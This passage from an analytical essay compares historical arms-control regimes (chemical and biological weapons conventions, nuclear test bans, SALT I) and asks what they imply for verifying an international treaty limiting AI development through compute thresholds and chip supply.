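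In November 2019, the treaty's members changed the schedules for the first time, adding Novichok agents. The change took effect in June 2020. Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules.

The general-purpose criterion worked as law throughout. Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal in 2018, and would have been even if nobody had ever listed it. But a general ban doesn't specify which buildings inspectors should visit or what they should look for there. An AI treaty could also forbid building superintelligence by any method, and use a compute threshold to decide which training runs inspectors check. A violator couldn't then use the excuse that the method was new, but the ban wouldn't help anyone find the violator. Proving intent would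 also be harder than with poisons, because a company can train a very capable model for ordinary business.

The Novichok case also shows a problem with listing dangerous methods, since a public list of forbidden algorithms would tell people what to try. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this by listing approved techniques instead. A list of approved compounds would have been unworkable for the chemical industry, which constantly makes new ones for legitimate reasons.

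Despite these gaps, the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Kemp largely credits the shame attached to such weapons for restraint, and argued in 2014 that the few dictators who built them had been shunned and had lost power. But Syria's government joined the treaty in 2013, went on to use chlorine and sarin, and stayed in power until December 2024. Sarin was already on the treaty's list, so its use was a failure of will and enforcement that a more complete list would not have prevented.

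### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also has a general ban, but it has no inspectors and no mandatory declarations that anyone checks. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, had a veto.

The Soviet Union was meanwhile expanding a huge secret biological weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made vaccines and other medicines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after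 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

Much of the technology was familiar. The United States and Britain had run their own anthrax programs, and Western experts knew how to grow the bacteria in tanks. That knowledge was of limited use for detecting a weapons program because vaccine factories need similar tanks. The science was also changing, and Biopreparat's founders wanted to use new genetic engineering techniques. So the change in technology probably did more to tempt the Soviet government to cheat than to help it avoid detection.

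Governments later tried to add inspections, negotiating a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories at risk. A laboratory that trains leading AI models could similarly object that inspections would put its code at risk.

### Does a stable technology explain the outcomes?

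The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | What others watched or counted | What changed | Effect on verification | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Large plants, then declared sites and material | Centrifuges replaced huge diffusion plants | Secret plants became much harder to find | Most states that could build a bomb did not |
| Nuclear tests | Shaking of the ground, fallout | Sensors improved while the signal stayed the same | Smaller tests became detectable | Left out underground tests in 1963; the full ban is still not in force |
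| SALT I | Silos and submarine launch tubes | Each missile carried more warheads | The count stayed accurate but meant less | Both sides chose to deploy MIRVs |
| Chemical weapons | Listed chemicals and declared plants | Chemists invented agents outside the list | Inspectors could miss new agents, though the general ban covered them | Destroyed declared stockpiles; a few states cheated |
| Biological weapons | Nothing systematic | Genetic engineering was beginning | There were no inspections to weaken | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret program |

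Whether a technology is stable or changing does not by itself determine whether arms control works. States failed for decades to ban underground nuclear tests, even though the signal never changed and the instruments for detecting it steadily improved. Khrushchev didn't want inspectors to see how weak his country was. The Chemical Weapons Convention has not failed, even though chemists can always invent another poison, and there are only nine nuclear powers despite the spread of centrifuges.

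Political interest is a better explanation. Both superpowers wanted MIRVs and neither wanted to give up underground tests entirely, while most countries with centrifuges had little use for a bomb. This explanation can become circular, because any agreement can be taken as proof that both sides wanted it. In two cases, though, there is evidence besides the outcome. Khrushchev wrote down his reason for keeping inspectors out, and American advisers told their government that it could monitor a ban on MIRV tests, which it then chose not to seek.

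Ease of access explains much about the form the agreements took. In 1963 and 1972, the superpowers limited what they could monitor from outside each other's territory and left out whatever required on-site inspection, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of secrecy would predict.

How long a check remains useful depends on a stable link between what inspectors measure and the danger, and that link can hold even when the weapons change. Bomb designs have changed a great deal since 1963, but a one-kiloton explosion still shakes the ground as it did then. Silos hardly changed in the 1970s, but the number of silos soon gave little indication of the number of warheads. By this standard, a limit on training compute is closer to SALT I than to a test ban, because chips are easy to count, like silos, but researchers keep changing what a given number of them can do.

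Five cases can't settle the matter, especially since each outcome had several causes. Seeking a bomb became more politically damaging in the same decades that centrifuges spread, so nobody can say how many states would have built a bomb if the technology alone had changed. The cases count strongly against the idea that predictability alone makes states agree, because test-ban negotiators had a stable signal to work with and still failed. They give weaker support to the idea that unpredictability rules out agreement, and the chemical treaty is good evidence against it.

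### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies did. The detection threshold for underground tests fell tenfold between 1958 and 2026. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, inspectors would need a tenfold improvement about every 25 months to keep up. Treaty changes are also slow, and the new chemical schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. At that rate of progress in AI, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall about twelvefold in 27 months, so an AI treaty would need a technical body that could change the limits without every member's agreement.

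Commercial use also makes inspection harder. No company had a business reason to own missile silos, so a satellite analyst who saw one knew its purpose. AI chips are more like chemical plants, since thousands of firms use them for lawful work and have secrets to protect. The chemical treaty shows that governments can persuade an industry to accept inspectors. But chemical inspectors need only look for certain substances, and most companies can allow this without revealing what makes the business valuable. An inspector at a leading AI company would need to check the training run, which is also the company's most valuable secret.

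States also cannot rely as much on watching from outside, which Harack and colleagues consider of limited use for checking rules about computing. An AI treaty that limited only what outsiders can see, as the 1963 and 1972 agreements did, would contain little more than a limit on large data centers.

The supply of chips gives AI inspectors an advantage that nuclear inspectors no longer have. Nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge with ordinary engineering, but advanced AI chips still come from very few factories. That advantage may not last. Kemp points out that making centrifuges took state-of-the-art tools in the 1950s, and that this barrier disappeared over the 1970s and 1980s as manufacturing improved. If efficient AI training someday needs only chips that many countries can make, counting the output of a few factories will no longer be enough.

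Political restraint may also work less well for AI. Kemp's remedy of giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb depends on only states being able to build one. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell far enough, a company or a small group might train one, and diplomacy would influence them much less. SALT I began once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and destroy the other in return, so neither could expect to win the race outright. Daley warns that there may be no comparable balance in AI if the leading state can expect a lasting monopoly.
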